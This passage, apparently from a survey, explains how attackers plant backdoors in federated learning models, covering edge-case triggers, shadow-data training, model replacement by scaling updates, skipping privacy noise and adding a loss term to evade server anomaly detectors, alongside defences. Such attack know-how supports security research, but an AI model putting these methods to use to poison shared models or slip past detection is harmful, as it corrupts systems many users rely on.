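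The digit task of Wang and colleagues has the same number of clients, the same number per round and the same wrong label, but its 7s were written by Swedish priests of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Together the two results suggest that "reads 7 as 1" is too broad a description of a backdoor for judging how hard it is to plant, although they are not a controlled test of rarity because the networks and attacks also differ. An attacker who wants a narrow failure on unusual handwriting has an easier task than one who wants the model to misread many ordinary people's handwriting.

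Rarity does not guarantee success, as the more recent tests by Dao and colleagues show. The attacker controlled 10% of clients, which the server picked at random, and the server used plain averaging. The table gives the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the number of rounds for which the rate then stayed above 50%:

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: success / rounds it lasted | FEMNIST handwriting: success / rounds it lasted |
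|---|---|---|
| Edge-case | 46.6% / 0 | 91.6% / 198 |
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58.2% / 263 | 65.2% / 48 |

On handwriting, the edge-case backdoor was stronger and lasted longer than a simple patch of pixels, but on photographs it was weaker. The benchmark's general conclusion is that edge-case backdoors persist better, but the photograph results under plain averaging do not support it. The edge-case backdoor's persistence score of zero on photographs is partly a product of the measure, because the backdoor peaked at 50.5%, barely above the 50% line.

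### Planting a trigger without task data

An attacker who uses an artificial trigger, such as a patch of pixels, does not need to know which inputs are rare, because they can put the patch on any input. They also need much less task data. *DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who simulates clients in software, so the clients have no genuine data. The attacker instead uses a shadow dataset, which can consist of unrelated images or noise.

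The attacker has two goals when training on this set. For clean shadow images, the new model's outputs should match those of the current global model. For the same kind of images with the trigger added, the output should be the attacker's chosen label. In symbols, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{x \in D_{sc}} \mathcal{L}\big(w'(x), w(x)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{\tilde{x} \in D_{sp}} \mathcal{L}\big(w'(\tilde{x}), y_t\big)$$

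where $w$ is the global model, $w'$ the attacker's version, $D_{sc}$ the clean shadow images, $D_{sp}$ those with the trigger, and $y_t$ the chosen label. The number $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between the two goals, and the team kept it at 1. The first sum does the work that correctly labelled task data would normally do. A photograph of a road sign has no correct label in a classifier of animals and vehicles, but the global model still produces some output for it, and the attacker trains the new model to preserve that output.

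The team first tested this on single models, without honest clients. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent:

| Images the attacker used | CIFAR-10 task | CIFAR-100 task | GTSRB task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.17 / 100 | 78.97 / 100 | 93.17 / 100 |
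| CIFAR-100 | 89.14 / 100 | 79.09 / 100 | 93.13 / 100 |
| GTSRB | 88.93 / 99.81 | 78.46 / 100 | 93.34 / 100 |
| Gaussian noise, wide spread | 88.90 / 98.36 | 78.06 / 96.72 | 93.08 / 99.35 |
| Gaussian noise, narrow spread | 89.02 / 79.63 | 78.19 / 75.25 | 92.60 / 83.54 |
| Uniform noise | 89.06 / 93.19 | 78.17 / 95.45 | 93.23 / 97.99 |

Real images from the wrong task worked almost as well as images from the right task, with accuracy within about one point. Noise with a wide spread did slightly worse.

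The federated experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them fake by default, and the server picked 20 clients per round. The attacker used traffic signs against the two CIFAR tasks and CIFAR-100 against the traffic-sign task. These results come from a server running FLAME, a defence that discards updates pointing in unusual directions:

| Fake clients | CIFAR-10 task | CIFAR-100 task | GTSRB task |
|---|---|---|---|
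| None (starting model) | 90.15 / 8.77 | 79.01 / 0.79 | 93.08 / 2.93 |
| 5% | 90.61 / 95.85 | 79.13 / 94.30 | 92.82 / 99.94 |
| 20% | 90.04 / 98.96 | 78.62 / 100 | 91.74 / 100 |

The success rates start above zero because the team counted test images that already belonged to the target class. The success rate still approached 90% when the team used wide-spread noise in the federated CIFAR-10 test.

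According to Li and colleagues, training can succeed with so little task data because the backdoor is a simple rule that links one fixed pattern to one label. The images behind the pattern only need to vary enough for the model to learn the pattern itself. They suspect that narrow-spread noise did worse because its images were too similar.

DarkFed's method preserves what the global model has already learned, so it suits a nearly finished model, like the one the experiments started with. Early in training, the model would have little accuracy to copy. The attacker needs little access to real training data but must have the current global model and control the loss function, so an ordinary user typing into an unmodified app could not carry out the attack. Without that access and control, an attacker would need real, correctly labelled examples to maintain accuracy.

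An attacker also cannot use unrelated images to train a semantic backdoor. To make a model misread Southwest planes, an attacker needs pictures of Southwest planes or something very similar, and a shadow set of traffic signs contains none. The tests cover only image classifiers, so they do not show whether random text would work for a keyboard model.

An attacker who doesn't need real data still needs to control enough clients. DarkFed's comparison attacks, which used real data, had success rates of about 98% with 20% of clients and about 0.5% with 1%, against a server that only clipped updates. The smallest share DarkFed tested for its own attack was 5%, and its argument that the attack is practical depends on fake clients being cheap enough for an attacker to reach such shares.

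### When the attacker's data has gaps

Most real clients have some task data, but of a lopsided kind. One hospital may treat only some of the diseases that a federation's model must recognise. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios*, studied this with an index of how unevenly the classes are spread:

$$HI = 1 - \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

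Here $N$ is the number of classes in the task and $n_c$ is the number each client has. The index is 0 when every client has every class and 1 when each has only one. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the index is about 0.67 when each client has four.

Existing attacks succeeded less often as the index rose. The researchers suggest this happened because a trigger learned on a few classes worked only on those classes, and because honest clients with lopsided data sent skewed updates that further suppressed the backdoor.

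The first reason seems to contradict DarkFed, whose attacker had no images from any of the task's classes. One possible explanation is that an attacker with only dog and cat images may teach the model that a dog with a patch is a bird, a rule that fails on a lorry. Noise contains no dogs or cats, so the model can rely only on the patch. The two papers used different networks, triggers and training methods, and neither tests this explanation directly.

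Mei and colleagues replaced the missing data with generated images. Their attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, to produce pictures that the global model classifies confidently, that are spread across the classes, and that vary within each class. In the most uneven settings, these pictures raised the success rate of existing attacks by 20% to 60%. *Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (2024) uses a similar generator against Scaffold, a version of federated learning that corrects for differences between clients' data. The attacker uses the generator to bring its local model closer to one trained on all the classes.

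Both methods extract information about other people's data from the model, so they require repeated access to the model. Mei and colleagues suggest cutting off that access as a defence, although clients normally need the model to train it.

An attacker who knows which classes honest clients hold can also choose whom to harm. The same paper describes a hypothetical federation of competing companies, one of which wants the model to fail only on a rival's type of customer. The researchers trained a backdoor to work only on chosen classes. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 78% of triggered images with one victim class and 65% with five. To do this, the attacker needs only an idea of which classes the rival depends on, not the rival's records.

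### Predicting what honest clients will do

A backdoor fades when honest updates overwrite the parameters that carry it. An attacker who knew everyone's data could calculate those updates in advance and choose a malicious update that would survive them. Wen and colleagues approximate this with the data of a single client. If $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ is the model that the attacker sends and $\theta_i$ is the global model $i$ rounds later, the ideal attacker would choose $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ to minimise

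$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(D_b, \theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(D_c, \theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big) \Big]$$

This is the basic two-part loss from the start of the section, applied to the next $k$ rounds instead of to the model the attacker sends. The true $\theta_i$ depends on data the attacker cannot see, so the attacker simulates the training of a handful of honest clients, giving each a random batch of the attacker's own clean data. After each simulation, the attacker adjusts $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ so that the backdoor lasts through the simulated rounds. Drawing new batches each time keeps the result from depending on one guess about the other clients.

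In the more realistic of two tests, the attacker controlled one client in 100 randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500, or 50 rounds for Reddit. The server clipped updates by norm. Success rates after the last attack, averaged over the later rounds and five runs, were:

| Task | Basic attack | Attack that anticipates others |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classes split unevenly | 47.55% | 73.75% |
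| CIFAR-10, classes split evenly | 59.41% | 80.61% |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 10.97% | 31.26% |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 26.88% | 29.93% |

The gain was smallest for the tweet task, the only one with edge-case examples. It used the Lanthimos tweets from the earlier work, and success after the last attack was low with either method. This is further evidence that a backdoor can fade even when it targets rare inputs.

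The team also tested how much data the attacker needs for the simulation. In the unevenly split CIFAR-10 task, where honest clients had 500 images each, an attacker with only 100 could still predict their behavior well enough to help the attack, and more images helped further. Replacing the simulated clients' data with random noise was not enough, even though the attacker kept 500 real images for building the backdoor. DarkFed succeeded with noise because it only needed something to put the trigger on, but predicting how honest clients will change the model requires data that resembles theirs.

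The prediction became less useful as the classes were spread more unevenly across clients, because one client's data then resembles the others' less. The backdoor also became harder to plant as the number of clients per round grew. With more than 20, the attack needed more than its 100 rounds to work, and cross-device systems typically use hundreds.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary triggers fade because they are too closely tied to the main task, so honest clients' training on that task disturbs them. Their attack adjusts the trigger to widen the gap between how the model treats poisoned and ordinary inputs, which reduces the effect of honest updates on the backdoor. The attacker gets the benefit of a rare input without having to know which inputs are rare, but needs the current model to adjust the trigger.

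*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates different clients to find a trigger. The attacker controls one client out of 100 and expects to take part in about five of 50 rounds. To imitate clients that learn in different ways, the attacker makes several copies of the global model and trains each on a different part of the controlled client's data, at a different learning rate. The attacker then searches for a single trigger that works on all the copies.

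This held up when classes were very unevenly spread, which had weakened the attack of Wen and colleagues. With plain averaging and a mild imbalance, one DOPA client reached a success rate of 100%, while A3FL, an earlier attack that fits its trigger to the global model alone, reached 99.2%. With an extreme imbalance, DOPA stayed at 99.99% and A3FL fell to 17.02%. The paper calls its attacker black-box, but the attacker has strong access to the local process and is limited only in its access to data and the defence.

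Poisoned training may contribute less to the high scores of such triggers than it seems to. Dao and colleagues found that IBA, another attack that fits its trigger to the global model, had a success rate as high as 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had sent any poisoned update. The trigger used features that the clean model already associated with the target class. To measure what poisoning adds in attacks of this type, an evaluator has to test the optimised trigger on the clean model first.

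## What control of the local training process adds

A data poisoner controls a compromised client's training data but not its training process, and averaging dilutes the result. An attacker who controls the training program can counteract that dilution, as DarkFed and the attack by Wen and colleagues did. In the clearest case, multiplying the client's update once at the end of training lets that single client overwrite the global model.

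### What the attacker can change

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker who has fully taken over one or more clients, for instance by putting malware on phones. Like a data poisoner, this attacker controls the clients' training data, but they also control four things that a data poisoner does not.

The attacker sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data (epochs). In the CIFAR-10 tests, honest clients made two passes per round, while the attacker's clients made six at a lower learning rate. The low rate keeps the backdoored model close to the global one, which helps the backdoor last. But the backdoor's success rate on the photographs fell for a while after the attack before rising again. "How To Backdoor Federated Learning" attributes this dip to the low rate, because most models very close to the attacker's lack the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps, so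 they first move the global model away from the backdoor, and later training tends to bring it back. A higher rate for the attacker would avoid the dip but produce a model less like the global one.

The attacker also chooses the loss function. Ordinary next-word training measures the error at every word of a sequence (64 words in these tests). The attacker ends each sequence with the trigger sentence and counts the error only on its last word. The model learns to put "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" and otherwise changes little. A data poisoner can store the same sentences on the phone, but the standard program trains on all the other words too.

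The attacker can change the weights before the client sends them. In some versions of federated learning, clients apply a random mask to their weights to send less data, and a malicious client can skip that step. It can also multiply its whole update by a number, as model replacement requires.

Finally, an attacker who controls the software can look at the new global model after each round and change any of these settings in response. Someone who poisons a phone's stored text once, before training starts, cannot do this.

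### How one client can replace the global model

Bagdasaryan and colleagues derive their attack from the averaging formula, which they write with equal weights for all clients:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta w_t^k$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients in the whole federation, not just in the round, so the server learning rate $\eta$ is scaled differently than in the earlier FedAvg formula. If the server picks $m$ clients and sets $\eta = n/m$, each update has a weight of $1/m$ and the new model is the plain average of those clients' models.

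Suppose the attacker controls one client, $a$, and has trained a model $X$ that contains the backdoor and still does its normal task well. The attacker wants $X$ to become the next global model. Putting $X$ on the left and separating the attacker's update from the honest ones gives

$$X = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \Big( \Delta w_t^a + \sum_{k \ne a} \Delta w_t^k \Big)$$

Solving for the attacker's update gives

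$$\Delta w_t^a = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \ne a} \Delta w_t^k$$

The attacker has $X$ and received $w_t$ from the server, but cannot see the honest updates in the last term. Near the end of training these mostly cancel out, so the attacker drops them:

$$\Delta w_t^a \approx \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

The attacker multiplies the difference between the backdoored model and the global model by $n/\eta$ to cancel the factor of $\eta/n$ in the server's formula.

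*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) uses a scaling factor for clients with different amounts of data. It is the total number of training examples in the round, divided by the product of $\eta$ and the number of examples the attacker's client holds. A client with more data therefore needs less scaling. By the same arithmetic, a client that overstates how much data it has can achieve part of the effect of scaling without enlarging its update.

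### The same attack on a single weight

In a simple example, a model has one weight, currently 1.00, and an attacker who controls one of ten clients wants to raise it to 1.50. The server takes the plain average of the clients' updates. The nine honest clients each submit a change of at most 0.05 in either direction, and these changes sum to about zero.

Without scaling, the malicious client reports a weight of 1.50, a change of 0.50. The server divides this change by ten, so the new weight is 1.05. Honest training in later rounds may remove the remaining 0.05.

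With scaling, the attacker multiplies the change by ten. The client sends a change of 5.00, which is the same as reporting a weight of 6.00. The server divides this change by ten, and the new weight is 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50, the value the attacker wanted.

The scaled change is at least 100 times as large as any honest one, so a server that can see individual updates would easily detect it. Norm clipping with a limit of 0.50 would bring the result back to 1.05. Secure aggregation would hide the attacker's 6.00, since the server would learn only the total. An attacker can also train a model to pass the server's anomaly checks, but must know something about them.

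### What model replacement takes for granted

The method depends on the honest updates cancelling out and on the attacker using roughly the right factor. The single weight shows what happens when either assumption fails:

| Case | Change the attacker sends | Sum of honest changes | New global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.50 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Correct factor (10) | 5.00 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Factor too small (5) | 2.50 | 0 | 1.25 |
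| Factor too large (20) | 10.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Correct factor, honest clients still agree on a direction | 5.00 | −1.00 | 1.40 |

The last row describes the early part of training, when all clients are learning the same patterns, such as frequent words and basic shapes. Their updates then point the same way and add up to a large change. Later, the updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and tend to cancel. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this by planting the Astoria backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds quickly disappeared, but those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last.

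The team points out that federated models often keep training after they have converged, while people are using them. An attacker who cannot choose when the server picks a compromised client would therefore still have a good chance of being picked at a suitable time, so requiring a nearly converged model restricts the attacker less than it may seem to.

The factor $n/\eta$ is harder to obtain, because a client may not be able to see the size of the federation or the server's learning rate. The team suggests that an attacker could estimate the factor by raising it from round to round and checking whether the backdoor appears. This requires repeated participation, since an attacker with a single phone that the server picks once can try only one value.

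The attacker does not have to guess the factor exactly. In the Reddit word-prediction task the correct factor was 100, but smaller factors still produced high success rates. They also made the update smaller and left the submitted model better at its normal task. Factors well above 100 did not ruin the global model's accuracy either. An inexact factor mattered less in the real network than for the single weight, where a factor of 20 overshot the target by 0.50.

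An attacker with several clients also has to coordinate them. If two malicious clients in the example each sent a change of 5.00, the weight would overshoot to 2.00. In the experiments, malicious clients that the server picked for the same round split one scaled update.

### Fewer clients than data poisoning

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model replacement with a baseline that poisoned data and did no scaling. When one malicious client took part in a single round, model replacement raised the success rate to almost 100% immediately, and the baseline failed to plant the backdoor. They then let the attacker control a fixed share of clients for 100 rounds and averaged the success rate over those rounds:

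| Task | Clients in total / per round | Model replacement | Data poisoning with a similar result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 / 10 | 1% of clients | 20% of clients |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 83,293 / 100 | 0.01% of clients | 2.5% of clients |

On CIFAR-10, one client that controlled its local training achieved the same high success rate as 20 clients that only poisoned their data. The Reddit percentages are the shares of clients needed to reach an average success rate of 50%.

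The Reddit figures do not match the paper's introduction, where an attacker needs 8 of 80,000 clients for 50% success with model replacement and 400 with data poisoning. Eight clients are 0.01% of 80,000, as in the results, but 400 are 0.5%, whereas the 2.5% in the results would be 2,000 clients. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many clients as model replacement, depending on which passage is right. The abstract of the version that Bagdasaryan and colleagues published in 2020 does not settle the question, because it gives no counts and states only that model replacement "greatly outperforms training-data poisoning". Either ratio supports that conclusion, but neither passage should serve as a precise estimate without the other.

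The ratio depends partly on the number of clients per round. The baseline becomes much weaker as that number grows, while model replacement does not, because its scaling factor offsets the averaging. The gap would probably be wider in a federation that picks 1,000 phones per round than in these tests, at least if the server had no defence.

The global model also changed slowly in the CIFAR-10 tests. With $\eta = 1$ and 100 clients in total, each update had a weight of one hundredth, so the ten clients in a round moved the global model only a tenth of the way to their average. Model replacement cancels this out in one step, but data poisoning has to build up its effect over many rounds, and the test lasted only 100 rounds. Data poisoning might have done better if the server had applied the full average.

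The baseline may also have been stronger than strict data poisoning, because the paper's general description of it allows the attacker to change the learning rate and the number of passes. If so, the comparison mostly measures the value of scaling the update, and is weaker evidence of what the other kinds of control add. The number of clients alone is also a poor measure of an attack's difficulty, because taking over a phone's training software is harder than typing into its keyboard.

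### Fitting the trigger to the current model

Model replacement strengthens the attacker's update but doesn't change the trigger. An attacker who can read the model can instead look for a trigger that the model will learn easily. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) was motivated by a weakness in earlier attacks of this kind, whose triggers could work perfectly on the attacker's local model but poorly on the global model after averaging. In its tests, an earlier attack called F3BA immediately reached 100% success on the local model but less than 20% on the global model during the first few rounds.

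A3FL searches for a trigger that works on two models. One is the current global model, $w_t$. The other, $w'_t$, is a copy of it that the attacker has trained to label triggered images correctly, which imitates a server that knows the trigger and tries to remove the backdoor. The attacker looks for the trigger $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(w_t(x \oplus \delta), \tilde{y}\big) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}\big(w'_t(x \oplus \delta), \tilde{y}\big)$$

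averaged over the compromised client's images. Here $x \oplus \delta$ is an image with the trigger added, $\tilde{y}$ is the attacker's chosen label, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second model counts.

This search needs white-box access for three reasons. To improve the trigger, the attacker has to calculate how changing each of its pixels would affect the error, which means working backwards through the model's parameters. To make $w'_t$, the attacker needs a complete copy of the model to train. And because the global model changes every round, the attacker has to repeat the search whenever the server picks a compromised client. Someone who sees only the model's outputs could do none of this directly.

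A3FL uses little other control over local training. Once the client has a trigger, it adds the trigger to a quarter of its images and trains with the same settings as an honest client. The attack is therefore close to data poisoning with white-box access, one of the combinations that Shejwalkar and colleagues rejected. On a phone, the difference from model poisoning hardly matters, because reading the model in the middle of a round and altering the data before training both require breaking into the training software. The difference would matter in a system that protected the update but let the client's owner read the model.

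The main tests of A3FL used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker acted only in the last 100 of 2,000 rounds. With one compromised client and a server that clipped updates, A3FL had a success rate of 99.75%, compared with 13.9% for the best of four other attacks. With five compromised clients, its success rate was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attack stopped, while the other attacks' rates soon fell below 50%. The global model's ordinary accuracy never fell by more than 0.28%.

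Under norm clipping, changing the weight on the second model, used to anticipate a server that unlearns the trigger, moved the success rate by only about half a percentage point, even when the weight was set to zero. Fitting the trigger to the current model was enough there, which suggests that most of the benefit came from read access alone.

The tests favor the attacker in some ways. One of 100 clients would take part in about ten of the last 100 rounds, far more often than any one phone in a large federation, and the model had almost finished training. Further reasons for caution about the high scores are that A3FL is weak when classes are spread very unevenly across clients, and that a fitted trigger may work without any poisoning.

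An attacker may need less access to the model to make a trigger for text than for images. In the attack with a changing trigger, Wang and colleagues fit image triggers to the model's parameters, much as A3FL does. Words can't be adjusted in small steps, so for text the attacker uses rare words as the trigger and searches for the best places to put them. The search replaces one word at a time with a placeholder and measures how much the model's output changes, which requires the output scores but not the parameters. The rest of the attack still needs the parameters, because the client's loss function penalises distance from the global model.

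### Skipping the noise that privacy requires

Some federations use a form of differential privacy in which each client limits how much any training example can affect its update, then adds random noise before sending it. A smaller privacy budget, $\epsilon$, requires more noise. The noise also weakens a backdoor, provided the malicious clients add it.

Local differential privacy is therefore a good test of what control of local training adds. A compliant attacker poisons the client's data but leaves the privacy step unchanged, either by choice or because they cannot change it, while a non-compliant attacker removes it.

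Naseri and colleagues compared the two attackers on handwritten digits, with 100 clients that all took part in every round. With 30 malicious clients and no privacy protection, the backdoor succeeded 97% of the time. When every client added noise, including the malicious ones, the success rate fell to 35%, and ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to about 70%. When only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor worked better than it had with no privacy protection, so a defence that relies on the attacker's cooperation can be worse than none. The noise probably obscured the honest updates but not the malicious ones. Ordinary accuracy still fell, to about 76%.

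*Your Privacy My Cloak* describes a newer comparison with defences on the server as well. Its compliant attacker controls the client's data and training settings but lacks the operating-system privileges needed to alter the noise step. Its non-compliant attacker has full control of the device and sends updates without noise. In the MNIST digit tests, the server picked 30 of 120 clients per round, and the researchers varied how many of the 30 were malicious. Without a server defence, and with $\epsilon = 5$, the success rates were:

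| Malicious clients among the 30 | Attacker adds the noise | Attacker skips the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.89% | 88.91% |
| 4 | 82.31% | 99.85% |
| 6 | 96.56% | 99.95% |

Skipping the noise helped most when the attacker had few clients. It also helped more when privacy was stricter. With six malicious clients and $\epsilon = 1$, the success rate was 77.27% with the noise and 99.66% without it.

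The researchers then added six defences meant to filter out malicious updates. The next table gives the success rate with six malicious clients and $\epsilon = 5$. The numbers in brackets are the percentages of malicious and honest updates that the defence kept. A success rate near 10% means the backdoor failed, since there are ten digits.

| Defence | What it examines | Attacker adds the noise | Attacker skips the noise |
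|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | How each updated model behaves | 95.61% (100 / 100) | 10.66% (4 / 100) |
| FLAME | The directions of the updates | 69.25% (37 / 59) | 11.36% (2 / 70) |
| MESAS | Six statistical measures of the updates | 79.60% (88 / 78) | 99.80% (89 / 95) |
| FLShield | Other clients' votes on the updates | 82.19% (37 / 40) | 91.89% (45 / 44) |
| Multi-Krum | Distances between updates | 77.49% (36 / 57) | 99.99% (98 / 42) |
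| FreqFed | Frequency patterns in the updates | 12.12% (7 / 69) | 100.0% (98 / 42) |

Using the extra control to skip the noise sometimes weakened the attack. DeepSight and FLAME removed nearly all the noise-free malicious updates because they looked different from the noisy honest ones. DeepSight removed no updates when the attacker added the noise, so the weaker attacker did far better against it. By contrast, Multi-Krum and FreqFed kept almost all the noise-free malicious updates and discarded more than half of the honest ones. Multi-Krum probably did this because noise spreads the honest updates apart and the defence selects updates that lie close together.

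Averaged over four datasets and all six defences, the compliant attacker succeeded 57.5% of the time and the non-compliant one 51.9%, with very wide variation for both. Control over the noise step gave a clear advantage on an undefended server, but no consistent one against these defences. An attacker who did not know the server's defence could not tell in advance whether skipping the noise would help.

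The results for text are less useful because the model learned little. It classified ordinary Sentiment140 tweets correctly only about 55% to 65% of the time, and guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right. Both attackers usually had success rates above 90%, but this is weak evidence that they could hide a backdoor in a model that works well.

### What would take the control away

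A server can perform some steps itself instead of trusting clients to do them. Naseri and colleagues also tested central differential privacy, in which the server clips the updates and adds the noise, so the attacker cannot opt out. On CIFAR-10 with ten malicious clients out of 100, this lowered the backdoor's success rate from about 58% to about 30%. Local noise lowered it to about 36%, but only when the malicious clients added it too. Ordinary accuracy was similar in both cases, at 79% and 78%. However, central differential privacy requires clients to trust the server with their updates, which conflicts with secure aggregation unless clients can prove that they clipped their updates correctly.

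Clipping and proofs of clipping limit only the size of an update. They do not check whether the client used the prescribed loss function or trained at all. Removing the attacker's remaining control over local training requires some assurance about the software on the client.

Remote attestation offers some protection against modified training programs. The device signs a statement about its own state and the app it is running, and the server refuses devices whose statements do not match an approved version. This would stop someone from joining with a modified training program on an ordinary computer, and it would make large numbers of simulated clients, like those in DarkFed, much harder to create. But the protection is only as strong as the device's own security, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that when thousands of users take part, device security guarantees alone do not appear able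 to keep out every malicious participant.

Trusted hardware on the client could go further. The whole training program would run inside a protected area of the processor, and the server would accept only updates signed by that program. If the global model also stayed encrypted outside the protected area, the attacker could neither read the current model nor change the training. Model replacement would be impossible, as would the A3FL search. The table compares these measures, assuming that each works as designed:

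| Measure | Learning rate, passes and loss | Weights sent back | Reading the current model | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, by the server or with a proof | Still free | Limited in size only | Still possible | Still possible |
| Attestation of device and app | Fixed by the approved app | Fixed by the approved app | Blocked unless the attacker breaks the device's security | Still possible |
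| All training inside trusted hardware | Fixed | Fixed | Blocked if the model stays encrypted outside | Still possible |

Even the strongest measure leaves data poisoning possible, so in effect it would turn a strong attacker into a weak one.

Public accounts of deployed systems, such as Google's, describe attestation more often than trusted training on clients. In a 2024 review of production systems, Daly and colleagues proposed trusted execution environments, but a main aim was to verify that the server protects privacy as promised. This would protect clients from a dishonest server but would not stop dishonest clients.

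Some defences still assume that attackers follow the prescribed training. In SCRUB-FL, Wehbi and colleagues expect malicious clients to comply because a client that deviates risks detection and exclusion. That risk gives attackers a reason to comply but does not force them to. The defence also assumes that a malicious client cannot see which of its examples the search flags, although the search runs on the attacker's own device. Compliance is plausible for a keyboard app that admits only attested phones, but much less so for the crowd-sourced projects that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe, which accept anyone who runs the training software, including people who have modified it.

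## What the attacker knows about the deployed defence

The defence usually runs on the server, where the attacker can't see it, and what the attacker knows about it can decide whether a backdoor succeeds. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026), a study of language models that clients jointly train to follow instructions, tested Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. It reports that Krum held the attack success rate close to zero as long as clean clients were in the majority. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 97% success rate against Krum on photographs, with one malicious client out of 20. That attacker knew the rule and saw the honest clients' updates before choosing what to send. The attack in the instruction-tuning study used poisoned data scattered among clients,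 which requires no knowledge of the server. The tasks and models also differ, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

### Degrees of awareness

An unaware attacker does not know whether the server runs a defence. An attacker who guesses the type of defence might expect the server to distrust unusually large updates, and prepare for that without knowing the exact rule. One who knows the rule could know, for example, that the server uses Multi-Krum, and one who also knows the settings has details such as how many updates Multi-Krum keeps. An attacker may also be able to observe whether earlier updates affected the global model.

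| Awareness | What the attacker has | Published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | No knowledge of whether the server runs a defence | G2uardFL attacker of Yu and colleagues; SCRUB-FL attacker of Wehbi and colleagues |
| Guesses the type | A general expectation about what the server will distrust | "Black-box" attacker with a changing trigger, who keeps the poisoned model close to the global one |
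| Knows the rule | The aggregation rule or filter and how it works | No-box data poisoner of Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| Knows the settings | The rule and its numbers, such as a clipping limit | Attackers of Sun and colleagues and of Fenaux and colleagues |
| Observes the effect | Evidence of whether earlier updates got through | POLAR attacker of Yu and colleagues |

The first four rows run from less knowledge to more. The last is separate because an attacker can have feedback without knowing anything else about the server. Feedback is easy to get for anyone who controls a client that takes part repeatedly, because they can try the trigger on each new global model. The owner of a phone that the server picks only once could still test the model in the finished app. G2uardFL, by Yu and colleagues, gives the example of 3DFed, an attack that adjusts itself using the results of the previous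 round.

POLAR, an attack that learns which layers to poison, suggests what an attacker can achieve without knowing the defence's settings. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues compared it with a plain pixel-pattern attack and an earlier attack that picks layers by a fixed procedure. With no defence, all three had average success rates of 90% to 91%. Against FLARE, which filters out unusual updates, the plain attack fell to 6%, the fixed procedure to 60% and POLAR to 74%. Yu and colleagues attribute POLAR's advantage to feedback from the server, but their reward formula compares two poisoned models that the attacker already holds. The server seems to influence the reward mainly through the global model from which the attacker builds both, so POLAR's 14-point lead over the fixed procedure is weak evidence for the value of feedback itself.

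Sometimes the server gives the attacker the defence's settings. In one form of differential privacy, each client clips its own update before the server adds noise, so the server has to tell every client the clipping limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a malicious client therefore always knows it.

In other defences the settings change from round to round. FLAME clips updates to the median size of those it receives. *FAROS* adjusts its sensitivity to how widely the clients' updates scatter each round. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federations without a central server, includes a defence whose acceptance threshold depends on the median and spread of the distances between updates and tightens as training goes on. An attacker could have the full code of any of these and still not know the threshold, because it depends on what honest clients send that round. Knowing the honest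 updates is therefore separate from knowing the rule and its settings, though the attacker can estimate the threshold by training honestly on the compromised client's data and measuring the result.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the anomaly penalty

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published several requirements for military ciphers, including what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle: a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so long as the key remains secret. Security researchers also apply the principle beyond ciphers, by assuming that the attacker knows how a system works.

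Bagdasaryan and colleagues apply it to anomaly detection, in which the server rejects updates that differ too much from what it considers normal. Secure aggregation rules this out, but the team tested it anyway, to find out whether model replacement would still work if a future system managed to combine the two. Their attacker knows the detection algorithm and builds it into the loss function for local training:

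$$\alpha\,E(w) + (1-\alpha)\,A(w)$$

Here $w$ is the model the attacker is training. The first term, $E(w)$, measures its errors on ordinary and backdoored examples together. The second, $A(w)$, measures how abnormal the model is by the detector's criterion, for example its distance from the global model. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. At 1 the attacker ignores the detector, while near 0 the attacker mostly tries to avoid detection and accepts a weaker backdoor.

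An attacker who knows what the server measures can use that measure as $A(w)$. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to guess and use a stand-in, usually distance from the global model, as the attacker with the changing trigger does. If the guess is wrong, the attacker weakens the backdoor and may still fail to hide it.

The resulting models evaded fairly sophisticated detectors, including ones that compare the direction of a submitted model with that of the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this partly to the variety among honest clients. People's data differ, so honest updates vary widely, and a detector strict enough to reject the backdoored model would also reject many honest ones. Using the penalty requires control of the loss function, so someone who can only type poisoned sentences into an unmodified keyboard app could not use it even if they knew every detail of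 the detector.

### Clipping when the attacker knows the limit

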